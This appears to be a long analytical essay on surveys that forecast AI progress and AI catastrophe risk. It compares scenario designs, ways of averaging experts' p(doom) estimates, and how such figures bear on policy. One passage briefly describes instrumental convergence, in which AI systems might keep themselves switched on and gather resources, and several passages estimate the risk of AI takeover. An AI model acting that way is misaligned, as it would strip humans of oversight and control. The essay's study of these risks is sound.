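| Creative work | Slow | Low |
| Customer service | Moderate | Low |
| Cars | Slow | High |
| Household robots | Slow | High |

If all six areas have equal weight, slow beats moderate by four areas to two. But someone who thinks automated research will drive all other progress might give research 60% of the weight and the other five areas 8% each. The same grades then add up to 68% for moderate and 32% for slow. If that person grades research as rapid instead of moderate, rapid comes first with 60%.

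| Weights and grade for research | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, research moderate | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Equal weights, research rapid | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Research 60%, graded moderate | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| Research 60%, graded rapid | 32% | 8% | 60% |

The weights don't have to be extreme to change the winner. If research is graded moderate and the other areas share the remaining weight equally, moderate overtakes slow once research has more than 37.5% of the weight. The grades matter too, since someone who thinks 27-hour tasks are closer to the moderate level than to the slow one would get a three-three tie with equal weights.

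The method of combining the grades can also decide the result. Panellists might score slow as 1, moderate as 2 and rapid as 3, and take the weighted average. With the grades and weights in the last row of the table, the average is 2.28, which is closest to moderate, even though moderate has only 8% of the weight.

The institute hasn't specified which weights or method its hypothetical panel should use. However, it asked respondents to divide 100 points among research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics, according to how much each matters for AI's economic impact. Their answers could serve as weights, though someone worried about cyberattacks would want different ones. Without agreed weights, forecasting the panel's vote also requires forecasting what its members will care about in 2030.

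### Four ways to repair the list

A survey can avoid the weighting problem by asking about each area separately. Karger and colleagues did this for household robots. They asked for the chance that, at the end of 2030, the median member of an expert panel will agree that people can buy a robot that does at least four of five chores. The robot must do those chores as well as the median human in more than 99% of attempts. The five chores are filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing laundry, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. The four-out-of-five rule fixes the weights in advance. A robot could qualify without cooking, which had the widest gap between demonstrations and the full task of the household tasks that Rivière and Denain reviewed.

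LEAP's experts spend about eight minutes on a question, so six separate questions would take about 48 minutes, more than the median time for an entire LEAP survey. We also can't tell from the answers how likely the combinations are. If someone gives rapid progress in research a 30% chance and slow progress in household robots a 60% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0% to 30%.

A grid of capability and adoption would handle a different kind of mixed future, in which AI is very capable but people barely use it. The three scenarios cover only capability. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24.2% of American work hours in 2030 if progress was rapid, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. Even then, people would do about three quarters of their work without it. With three levels each of capability and adoption, respondents would have to assign probabilities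 to nine cells. An equal split would put about 11% on every cell, including some that a respondent has hardly thought about, so the list of options could distort the answers more than it does with three scenarios.

Respondents have much more work to do when a survey asks for forecasts conditional on each cell of the grid. For each target year, the Economic Effects survey asked for eight numbers about economic growth: three overall, one for slow progress, one for moderate and three for rapid. One forecast for each of the grid's nine cells, plus the three overall, would bring the total to twelve, in a survey that already took respondents eight hours.

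Using ordered thresholds takes less work. A survey can ask for the chance that AI reaches at least a certain level, instead of asking which scenario fits best. "At least moderate" includes "at least rapid", so the second probability can't be higher than the first, and the difference between them is the chance that progress is moderate but not rapid. Two thresholds divide the range into three parts without overlaps or gaps. Separating stagnation from slow progress requires one more threshold.

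LEAP already uses this method for software. In its survey of April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. They also forecast the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The medians were between three and four hours, and the record at the time was an hour and a half. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes. People can start learning from a threshold forecast years before anyone votes on a scenario.

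A threshold works best on a single scale, so forecasters still need a rule for combining areas when the future is mixed. One option is "at least moderate in at least four of the six areas". On the grades above, AI reaches that level in only two areas, so the condition would not be met at the end of 2026. With this rule, people would all be forecasting the same event, even though some may think four is the wrong number.

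The smallest change is to add an explicit "other" option. If a future had to match a scenario in all six areas, "other" would cover 726 of the 729 combinations, so the institute would need to accept partial matches. If four matching areas were enough, each scenario would cover 73 combinations and "other" would still cover 510. The combinations aren't equally likely, but "other" would probably get a large share of the probability, and nobody would know what kind of future respondents had in mind. It would also be nearly useless as a condition for other forecasts, because it could include both a world with no progress in robotics and one with no progress in research.

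| Design | Separate numbers needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three scenarios, best match | 2 | The winner depends on unstated weights |
| A three-level question for each of six areas | 12 | Doesn't give the chance of combinations |
| Capability and adoption grid | 8 | Many cells that respondents know little about |
| Two ordered thresholds | 2 | Needs one scale or a rule for combining areas |
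| Three scenarios and "other" | 3 | "Other" may be large and uninformative |

The counts leave out the last number in each list, since it can be worked out by subtracting the others from 100%. Thresholds take respondents no more effort than the present question, but the institute's staff, rather than the panel, would have to choose the combining rule.

### Catastrophe forecasts that assume a scenario

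The Forecasting Research Institute most often uses its scenarios as conditions for other forecasts, so a future that mixes scenarios is a problem for those forecasts as well as for the original question. In May and June 2026, it asked LEAP's panel how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. These are the experts' median probabilities.

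| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A single forecaster can turn such numbers into an overall probability. She multiplies the risk in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adds the results. Suppose she gives the scenarios 25%, 50% and 25%, and agrees with the medians for 2100. If *m* is her risk under moderate progress, her overall risk is

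0.25 × 2% + 0.50 × *m* + 0.25 × 10% = 3% + 0.5*m*.

The institute's summary has no figure for moderate progress. If her *m* is between 2% and 10%, her overall risk is between 4% and 8%. For example, if *m* is 5%, her overall risk is 5.5%.

This calculation holds for one consistent person, but it need not hold for the medians of a group. The three invented forecasters below all give the scenarios 25%, 50% and 25%.

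| | Risk if slow | Risk if moderate | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2% | 4% | 60% | 17.5% |
| Second forecaster | 8% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Third forecaster | 1% | 4% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Median | 2% | 4% | 10% | 9% |

Each forecaster's answers are consistent, and the medians for slow and rapid progress are the same as LEAP's. Putting the medians into the formula gives 5%, but the median overall risk is 9%. Averages would satisfy the formula here because all three forecasters use the same scenario probabilities. When people also disagree about the scenario probabilities, simple averages can fail to satisfy it too. Anyone who wants the panel's overall risk should ask each panellist for it, or calculate it separately for each one.

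The 10% is also an average over everything that "rapid" includes. The risk could be about 10% in every rapid future, or it could be 5% in nine out of ten of them and 55% in the tenth, where AI goes far beyond the written scenario. A government would want moderate precautions for all rapid futures in the first case, but would mostly want early signs of the dangerous kind of progress in the second. The condition also covers only the years up to 2030, so in a "slow" future AI still has 70 years to become dangerous before 2100.

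### Forecasts that contradict each other

The Economic Effects survey asked each person for scenario probabilities, a forecast for each scenario and an overall forecast, so Karger and colleagues could test whether the answers were consistent with each other. They ran seven checks on the median forecasts. Some checks flagged only possible mistakes, such as a growth forecast outside the range from −2% to 30%, which might be a typing error.

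One check compared the overall forecast with the weighted average of the forecasts for the three scenarios. As written, it was extremely lenient, flagging an answer only if the two differed by more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who expected 2.5% growth overall would pass unless the weighted average of their scenario forecasts was above 15% or below −10%. A strict version would also have been wrong, because the median of a mixture isn't exactly the weighted average of the separate medians.

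Another check was whether the overall forecast lay between the lowest and highest of the three scenario forecasts. This is logically necessary if one of the scenarios must happen. If growth will be 2%, 3% or 4% depending on the scenario, an overall forecast of 5% makes no sense.

The researchers emailed experts and superforecasters whose answers failed a check and invited them to revise their answers, but told them to keep any that reflected their real beliefs. They didn't contact the general public. People who spent a lot of time on this could receive another $50. The researchers then removed forecasts that still fell outside the range, but didn't remove any for failing other checks.

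| Group | In the final sample | Kept for growth in both 2030 and 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 47 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 |
| General public | 401 | 261 |

The checks excluded 35% of respondents from the public on this question, and 44% on the share of adults in the labour force. Some of them may have been careless, and others may have found it hard to keep three scenarios apart. The checks barely changed the results. Economists' median forecast of growth to 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3% a year, and their overall forecast stayed at 2.5%.

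### How much does the scenario matter for growth?

Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the spread in the forecasts the scenarios accounted for. They split the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, into the part that comes from differences between scenarios and the part that remains within them.

Two invented forecasters illustrate the method. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects annual growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both are fairly sure what growth would be in each case. Differences between the scenarios then account for 89% of the variance in growth, so learning whether progress was rapid would remove most of the uncertainty about growth.

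The economists' real forecasts for 2030 were very different.

| Source of the variance in economists' growth forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Differences between scenarios account for the last two rows, or about 5%. That share was 6% for AI experts and 7% for the public. Among economists, it was also 6% for the wealth held by the richest tenth of households, but only 0.1% for median household income.

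For this calculation, the researchers also had to drop answers that were inconsistent with each other. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects growth near 8% if it happens, can't also be 80% sure that growth will be between 4% and 5%. The researchers dropped 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, according to the main text, but 6% to 16% according to the appendix.

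The 5% partly results from how the researchers grouped the scenarios. Respondents gave ranges only for their overall forecast and for rapid progress, so the calculation compares rapid progress with slow and moderate progress combined. The economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate progress. Counting that difference would add roughly three percentage points to the share, still leaving more than 90% of the variance within scenarios.

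The share is small mainly because economists didn't think rapid progress would make much difference to growth by 2030, compared with everything else that affects an economy. The low probability they gave it matters less. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, a 5% share means economists expected growth to be about one percentage point higher if it happened. If they had given it a 50% chance and changed nothing else, the share would have been only about 8%. In the February 2026 LEAP survey, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the Economic Effects survey, but the median overall forecast of growth was 2.5% in both.

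Vague labels could produce the same pattern. Two economists forecasting growth under "rapid" progress might both imagine superhuman research, but one might picture clumsy robots and the other robots in every factory. Their disagreement about AI would then look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the effect was small because people who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same direction. This is only partly reassuring, because people can depart in the same direction by very different amounts. The researchers also suggest that respondents may have relied too much on the survey's charts of past growth, which would have pulled the forecasts for all the scenarios towards the same number.

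The labels mean something to respondents. In LEAP's survey of June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. A difference of more than a million deaths would be surprising if panellists had no clear idea of what "rapid" meant. However, forecasts of global life satisfaction in 2040 mostly stayed at about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 regardless of AI progress, so "rapid" can be a useful condition for one forecast and nearly irrelevant to another.

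Karger and colleagues use their result to dispute the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. In their data, disagreement about growth within a scenario contributes 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities contributes only 0.3%. Even if three quarters of the 16.1% came from different readings of the scenario labels, the rest would still be more than ten times the 0.3%. But people who read "rapid" differently are disagreeing about how capable AI will be, so in that case most of the disagreement would support Cunningham's claim.

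The institute could test whether the label "rapid" causes part of the disagreement about growth by giving half of a panel of economists the label and its description, and the other half a measured condition, such as AI completing month-long software projects with 80% success and robots passing the four-out-of-five test. If the second group disagreed much less about growth, the label would be part of the cause.

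## What do combined estimates of AI catastrophe risk measure?

LEAP's catastrophe forecasts assumed slow or rapid progress, but most published figures for AI risk are single numbers that don't depend on a scenario. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median answer to a survey question. The mean was 16%, and at least a quarter of the respondents gave 19% or more.

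### Three ways to combine five answers

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 23%, and the median, the middle answer, is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability *p* into odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 20% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 9. It then multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root:

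(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) = 0.065.

Odds of 0.065 correspond to a probability of 0.065/1.065, or 6%.

The mean makes sense if you think one of the five forecasters is right and have no idea which. The mean is 23%, and 18 of those percentage points come from the most worried forecaster.

The median is the middle answer, so nobody can move it by making an extreme answer more extreme. This makes it suitable for a group in which some people may be careless or exaggerate. But it would still be 5% if the two highest answers were 6% and 7%, so it doesn't reflect how high the most worried people's estimates are.

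The geometric mean of odds treats each forecast as a noisy reading of the same evidence, and it gives a forecast of 0.1% as much influence as a forecast of 99.9%. If new evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, the combined odds also double, while the odds implied by the arithmetic mean of the probabilities would rise by only 28% in this example. But a single forecast of 0% makes the combined figure 0%, whatever the other forecasts are.

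| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 5% | 6% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 23% | 5% | 1.6% |
| The middle rises from 5% to 15% | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| The highest rises from 90% to 99.9% | 25% | 5% | 14% |

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compared these methods on researchers' forecasts of when AI will be able to do all human work. He found the geometric mean of odds appealing in theory, but only if extreme answers should be taken at face value. So many of the fitted forecasts were practically 0% or 100% that he had to replace them with less extreme ones before he could use it. When he replaced everything below 10% with 10%, and everything above 90% with 90%, the result was close to the ordinary mean. The same replacement raises the five forecasters' geometric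 mean from 6% to 24%, which is also close to their ordinary mean. Reporting the mean therefore treats 0.1% and 10% as nearly the same answer, even though the difference between them matters when the outcome is a catastrophe.

None of the three methods works well if people have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 10%, and each finds an independent reason to go down to 1%. All three methods give a combined estimate of 1%, but someone who knew both reasons should say about 0.09%.

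### Four questions about extinction

The 5% in the headlines came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group emailed everyone it could find who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It reached 18,459 working addresses in October 2023 and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

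Each respondent received one of three extinction questions at random. Nearly all of them also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table combines the paper's numbers with those in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| What respondents judged | Answers | Median | Mean |
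|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad", assuming such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The estimate for extinction caused by losing control of AI shouldn't be higher than the estimate for extinction caused by AI advances in general, because losing control is only one way those advances could cause extinction. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the mean estimates less than 1% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul made the same kind of error when they rated an event as more likely because the question supplied a cause for it.

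The fourth question has the lowest mean, even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment and the question assumes that very powerful AI will exist. Partition dependence would lower the answers, since an equal split gives 20% to each of five outcomes but 50% to each answer of a yes-or-no question. The difference in wording may also matter.

The choice of average also affects the apparent trend. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean for an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the first extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The 2023 medians for the five outcomes were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 75%. Each respondent's answers were supposed to total 100%, but the medians don't have to, so a reader can't treat them as a typical researcher's beliefs.

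### The 69 years between tasks and occupations

In the same survey, the combined forecasts put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at all "tasks" by 2047 and at all "occupations" by 2116. AI Impacts asked 1,714 respondents about tasks and another 774 about occupations. The gap between the two dates was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 editions.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see why people would stay ahead at any occupation for 69 years after machines had overtaken them at every task. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference, but suggest several possibilities. The occupations group first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Only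 the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have taken "occupations" to mean only physical work, or assumed, despite instructions not to, that employers would have to adopt the machines.

Even within the tasks group, people who named a year for a 50% chance chose one about 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied one 34 years away. AI Impacts weights the two formats equally, without evidence that either is more accurate.

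Adamczewski combined the tasks and occupations answers using medians, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends publishing two points on this curve instead of a single year, along with the range of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. He also found that people had reported the tasks result far more widely than the occupations result. Those who repeat "2047" usually give the tasks result without mentioning the occupations result.

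One of the survey's other forecasts already looks much too slow. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Problem, within 27 years. According to Scott Alexander, AI had solved a Millennium Problem by November 2026, about three years after the survey. One early result proves little about extinction, but this forecast was about the respondents' own field, which they know much better than they know whether humanity will survive.

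### Critics of the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify a mechanism for extinction.

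Other critics questioned who was answering the survey. AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has made AI risk a priority. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that senior researchers who get a lot of email would ignore it, as she had.

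Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to many such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people who worry about extinction had little extra reason to open it. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Past research suggests that surveys with this many invitations get response rates of around 10%, so this survey's 15% was fairly good. Among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman AI, the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

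Mitchell was right that senior researchers were less likely to take part. Those with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to do so as the average person contacted. This made little difference, though, because 59% of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

This is good evidence that the 5% figure didn't come from a few committed activists. It doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond think, and some of them, like Dietterich, declined because they disliked the questions. Grace's replies also deal mostly with who answered. In response to van Erven's complaint that the questions are vague, she concedes that it isn't clear what catastrophes people had in mind, and that some respondents wrote about risks other than extinction.

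AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and according to the FAQ, the results would be out soon. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 edition as the most recent large survey of experts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used a slower method than AI Impacts, which asked each researcher for quick answers. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute paid them for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy, which gave both groups a reason to share their best arguments.

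The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9%. Their median estimates for human extinction were 6% and 1%, respectively. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

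Four months of argument changed few minds. If both groups had been weighing the same evidence impartially, each should have taken the other's confidence as a reason to revise its forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and felt free to do so because nobody could embarrass them by proving them wrong for decades. In support, the researchers report that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

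Several participants gave simpler explanations under the announcement. They wrote that they had run out of energy by the time the two groups met, that replies to comments often took more than a week, and that written threads were a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject. If they are right, the tournament is weaker evidence that the disagreement can't be resolved.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already feared these risks were probably more willing to spend months discussing them, so 3% is the median for a self-selected group, not for AI experts in general.

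The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
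| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on these four, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, because independent errors tend to cancel. But errors in the same direction don't cancel, and on AI almost everyone was too cautious.

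The most accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction. The correlation between people's accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their estimates of long-run risk was close to zero. This weakens an earlier result, that the people who were best at predicting other participants' opinions gave lower risks. Nobody has shown that this skill helps anyone predict extinction.

More questions will close in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

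### From 5% to one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. It first showed them ten examples, such as a one in two chance of a coin landing tails, a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a one in ten million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. The median fell to one in 15 million for extinction and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

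A 5% risk of extinction is 750,000 times as large as a risk of one in 15 million. The choice of method for combining answers makes far less difference than that. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 400 million lives at 5% and about 530 at one in 15 million.

The follow-up both changed the format and added examples, so the result doesn't show which change had the effect. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may write 5% because it looks small. One in 20 is the same probability, but it looks very large next to the odds of a lightning strike. The examples could equally have pulled people's estimates too far down, since most of the public has no considered reason to rate extinction from AI as less likely than a random baby becoming president. Showing one group the odds format without examples, and another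 group the same examples as percentages, would separate the effects of the two changes.

Grace doubts that the effect is important for AI researchers. She argues that a person who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. They should give much lower ones if the 5% were a mistake that people correct when they think more carefully. An employee of the institute likewise expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected than the public, because they have firmer views or more practice with small probabilities.

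Both arguments are reasonable, but the public's answers changed so much that experts could be a thousand times less sensitive and still change their estimates by a factor of 750. AI Impacts could measure the effect on experts by giving a random half of its next respondents the "1 in X" version of the question.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of these figures. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as drivers of the same age, but nobody has a record of earlier species that built superhuman AI. An astronomer can use a well-tested theory to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but no comparable theory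 covers AI progress and the reactions of governments. That leaves personal judgment, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record with similar forecasts, though no such record can exist for extinction.

A forecaster's record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of accuracy on very unlikely events, because scoring rules barely penalize errors in very small probabilities. Suppose an event's true chance is 0.1%. Forecasting 1% adds only 0.000081 to the expected squared error, compared with forecasting the true chance. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, more than 100 times as much. Someone could therefore become a superforecaster while exaggerating every remote danger tenfold. The mistake is also hard to detect from outcomes. If 100 independent events each have a 0.1% chance, there is a 90% chance that none happens, and if each has a 1% chance, there is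 still a 37% chance that none does.

One reply is that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Every election and war is unique in some respects, yet forecasters still predict them better than chance. For AI, the rate at which new technologies have caused disasters suggests a tiny risk, while what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species appeared suggests a large one. No record of successful forecasts shows which comparison is the better guide.

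Grace makes the more practical reply that any decision to hurry or regulate a technology is already a bet on the future. She would rather hear the guesses of many informed people than leave the bet to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also thinks the survey refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey supports her on this even if every number in it is a rough guess. That doesn't make 5% a good estimate of the risk, and Grace says people should treat the forecasts as rough and investigate further.

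Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about the gap between 0.38% and 3%. No evidence so far shows which group is better at judging risks of this kind, so there is little basis for a policy that makes sense at one figure but not the other. But low estimates are unreliable for the same reason, and someone who rejects 3% for lack of a reference class can't then assume that the risk is practically zero.

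### What counts as doom?

People in the AI industry often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability of doom. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) says that it typically means the chance of human extinction this century. Some people instead mean the chance of extinction once there is transformative AI, which does all economically valuable work better than people. Others count any existential catastrophe, including one in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate covers only catastrophes before 2070 in which AI seeks power.

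Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving this century. If it does, she sees a 10% chance that it kills everyone before 2100 and a further 20% chance that people survive but permanently lose power. If it doesn't, she sees no risk of either outcome.

| What "p(doom)" means | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Extinction this century | 5% |
| Extinction this century, if transformative AI arrives | 10% |
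| Extinction or permanent loss of power this century | 15% |
| The same, if transformative AI arrives | 30% |

Four people with exactly her beliefs could give four different figures, averaging 15%. Comparing the tournament with the AI Impacts survey raises the same problem. The tournament counted extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people remained. AI Impacts also included severe disempowerment, and two of its three extinction questions set no deadline.

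Even with one definition, a total can combine very different futures. Growiec and Prettner separate extinction immediately after an AI takeover from later extinction, which could follow from a risk that builds up unnoticed or from a new ability that the AI acquires. A hypothetical 10% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it takes over, with no danger afterwards, gives the same total over 75 years as a steady risk of 0.14% a year. After 500 years, the first total is still 10%, but the second is about 50%. With the steady risk, people would also have decades to enjoy the benefits of AI and perhaps to notice the danger.

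Growiec and Prettner concentrate on AI takeover and leave out accidents and deliberate misuse by people. Adding those risks to a p(doom) raises the total, but they call for different remedies, such as keeping dangerous biological information out of chatbots. A government can't tell from the total alone which remedy it needs.

### Two camps and one average

An average is most misleading when few people hold a view close to it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The least worried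 experts tended to know the least about such ideas.

Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should explain the basic concepts better. Ignorance may well account for some of the disagreement, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the survey can't show that learning the concepts would change anyone's mind. The superforecasters in the tournament heard the arguments for months and mostly stayed unconvinced.

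The split isn't absolute. In Field's survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Adamczewski found strong polarisation in the same survey on a different question, the chance that AI could do every occupation by 2100, with many forecasts close to 0% and many others close to 100%.

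*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The mean of these two figures is 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, but neither is close to either group's estimate.

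The median is a poor summary of such a sample because a few missing replies can change it a lot. If 51 experts say 20% and 50 say 0.1%, the median is 20%. If two of the experts who said 20% don't reply, it drops to 0.1%, although nobody has changed their mind. The mean is about 10% in both cases, but nobody gave that answer. A survey could avoid the problem by publishing the size of each group and each group's typical answer, which takes only four numbers.

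## When should a scenario's probability change a decision?

People who disagree about the risk from AI can still agree on what to do, because many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above a certain level. To find that level, they need to know what a precaution costs and how much it would save.

### The threshold rule

Weather forecasters have a rule for when a probability should change a decision, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to 1922. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if some event happened. Without the precaution, the expected loss is the event's probability times L, so the precaution is worth taking if the probability is higher than C/L. For example, a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss is worth taking whenever the event has more than a 10% chance of happening (Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*).

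The forecaster who combined LEAP's conditional forecasts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 4% and 8%. Her government could build a reserve of food and medicine for $1 billion. If the reserve would save the country $50 billion in a catastrophe, the threshold for building it is a probability of 1/50, or 2%. Her whole range is above that, so she can recommend the reserve without refining her estimate. If it would save only $15 billion, the threshold is 6.7%, and the decision depends on where in her range the risk lies. At 4%, building the reserve loses $400 million on average, and at 8% it gains $200 million.

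The rule assumes that the precaution works. If the reserve had a 50% chance of surviving the catastrophe, the 2% threshold would rise to 4%, the bottom of her range.

Palmer and Richardson also relate the threshold rule to the Brier score. If a forecast's users have thresholds spread evenly between 0% and 100%, its average value to them depends directly on how much its Brier score improves on the score from always stating the event's usual frequency. Fewer than 1% of these users have a threshold between 0.1% and 1%, which helps explain why the score barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities.

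Budgets require more precise probabilities than yes-or-no decisions, because the best amount to spend changes with the probability. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Valuing an American life at about $10 million, and ignoring future generations, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk each year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. With his other assumptions unchanged, his formula gives a best share of zero for risks below about 0.24%.

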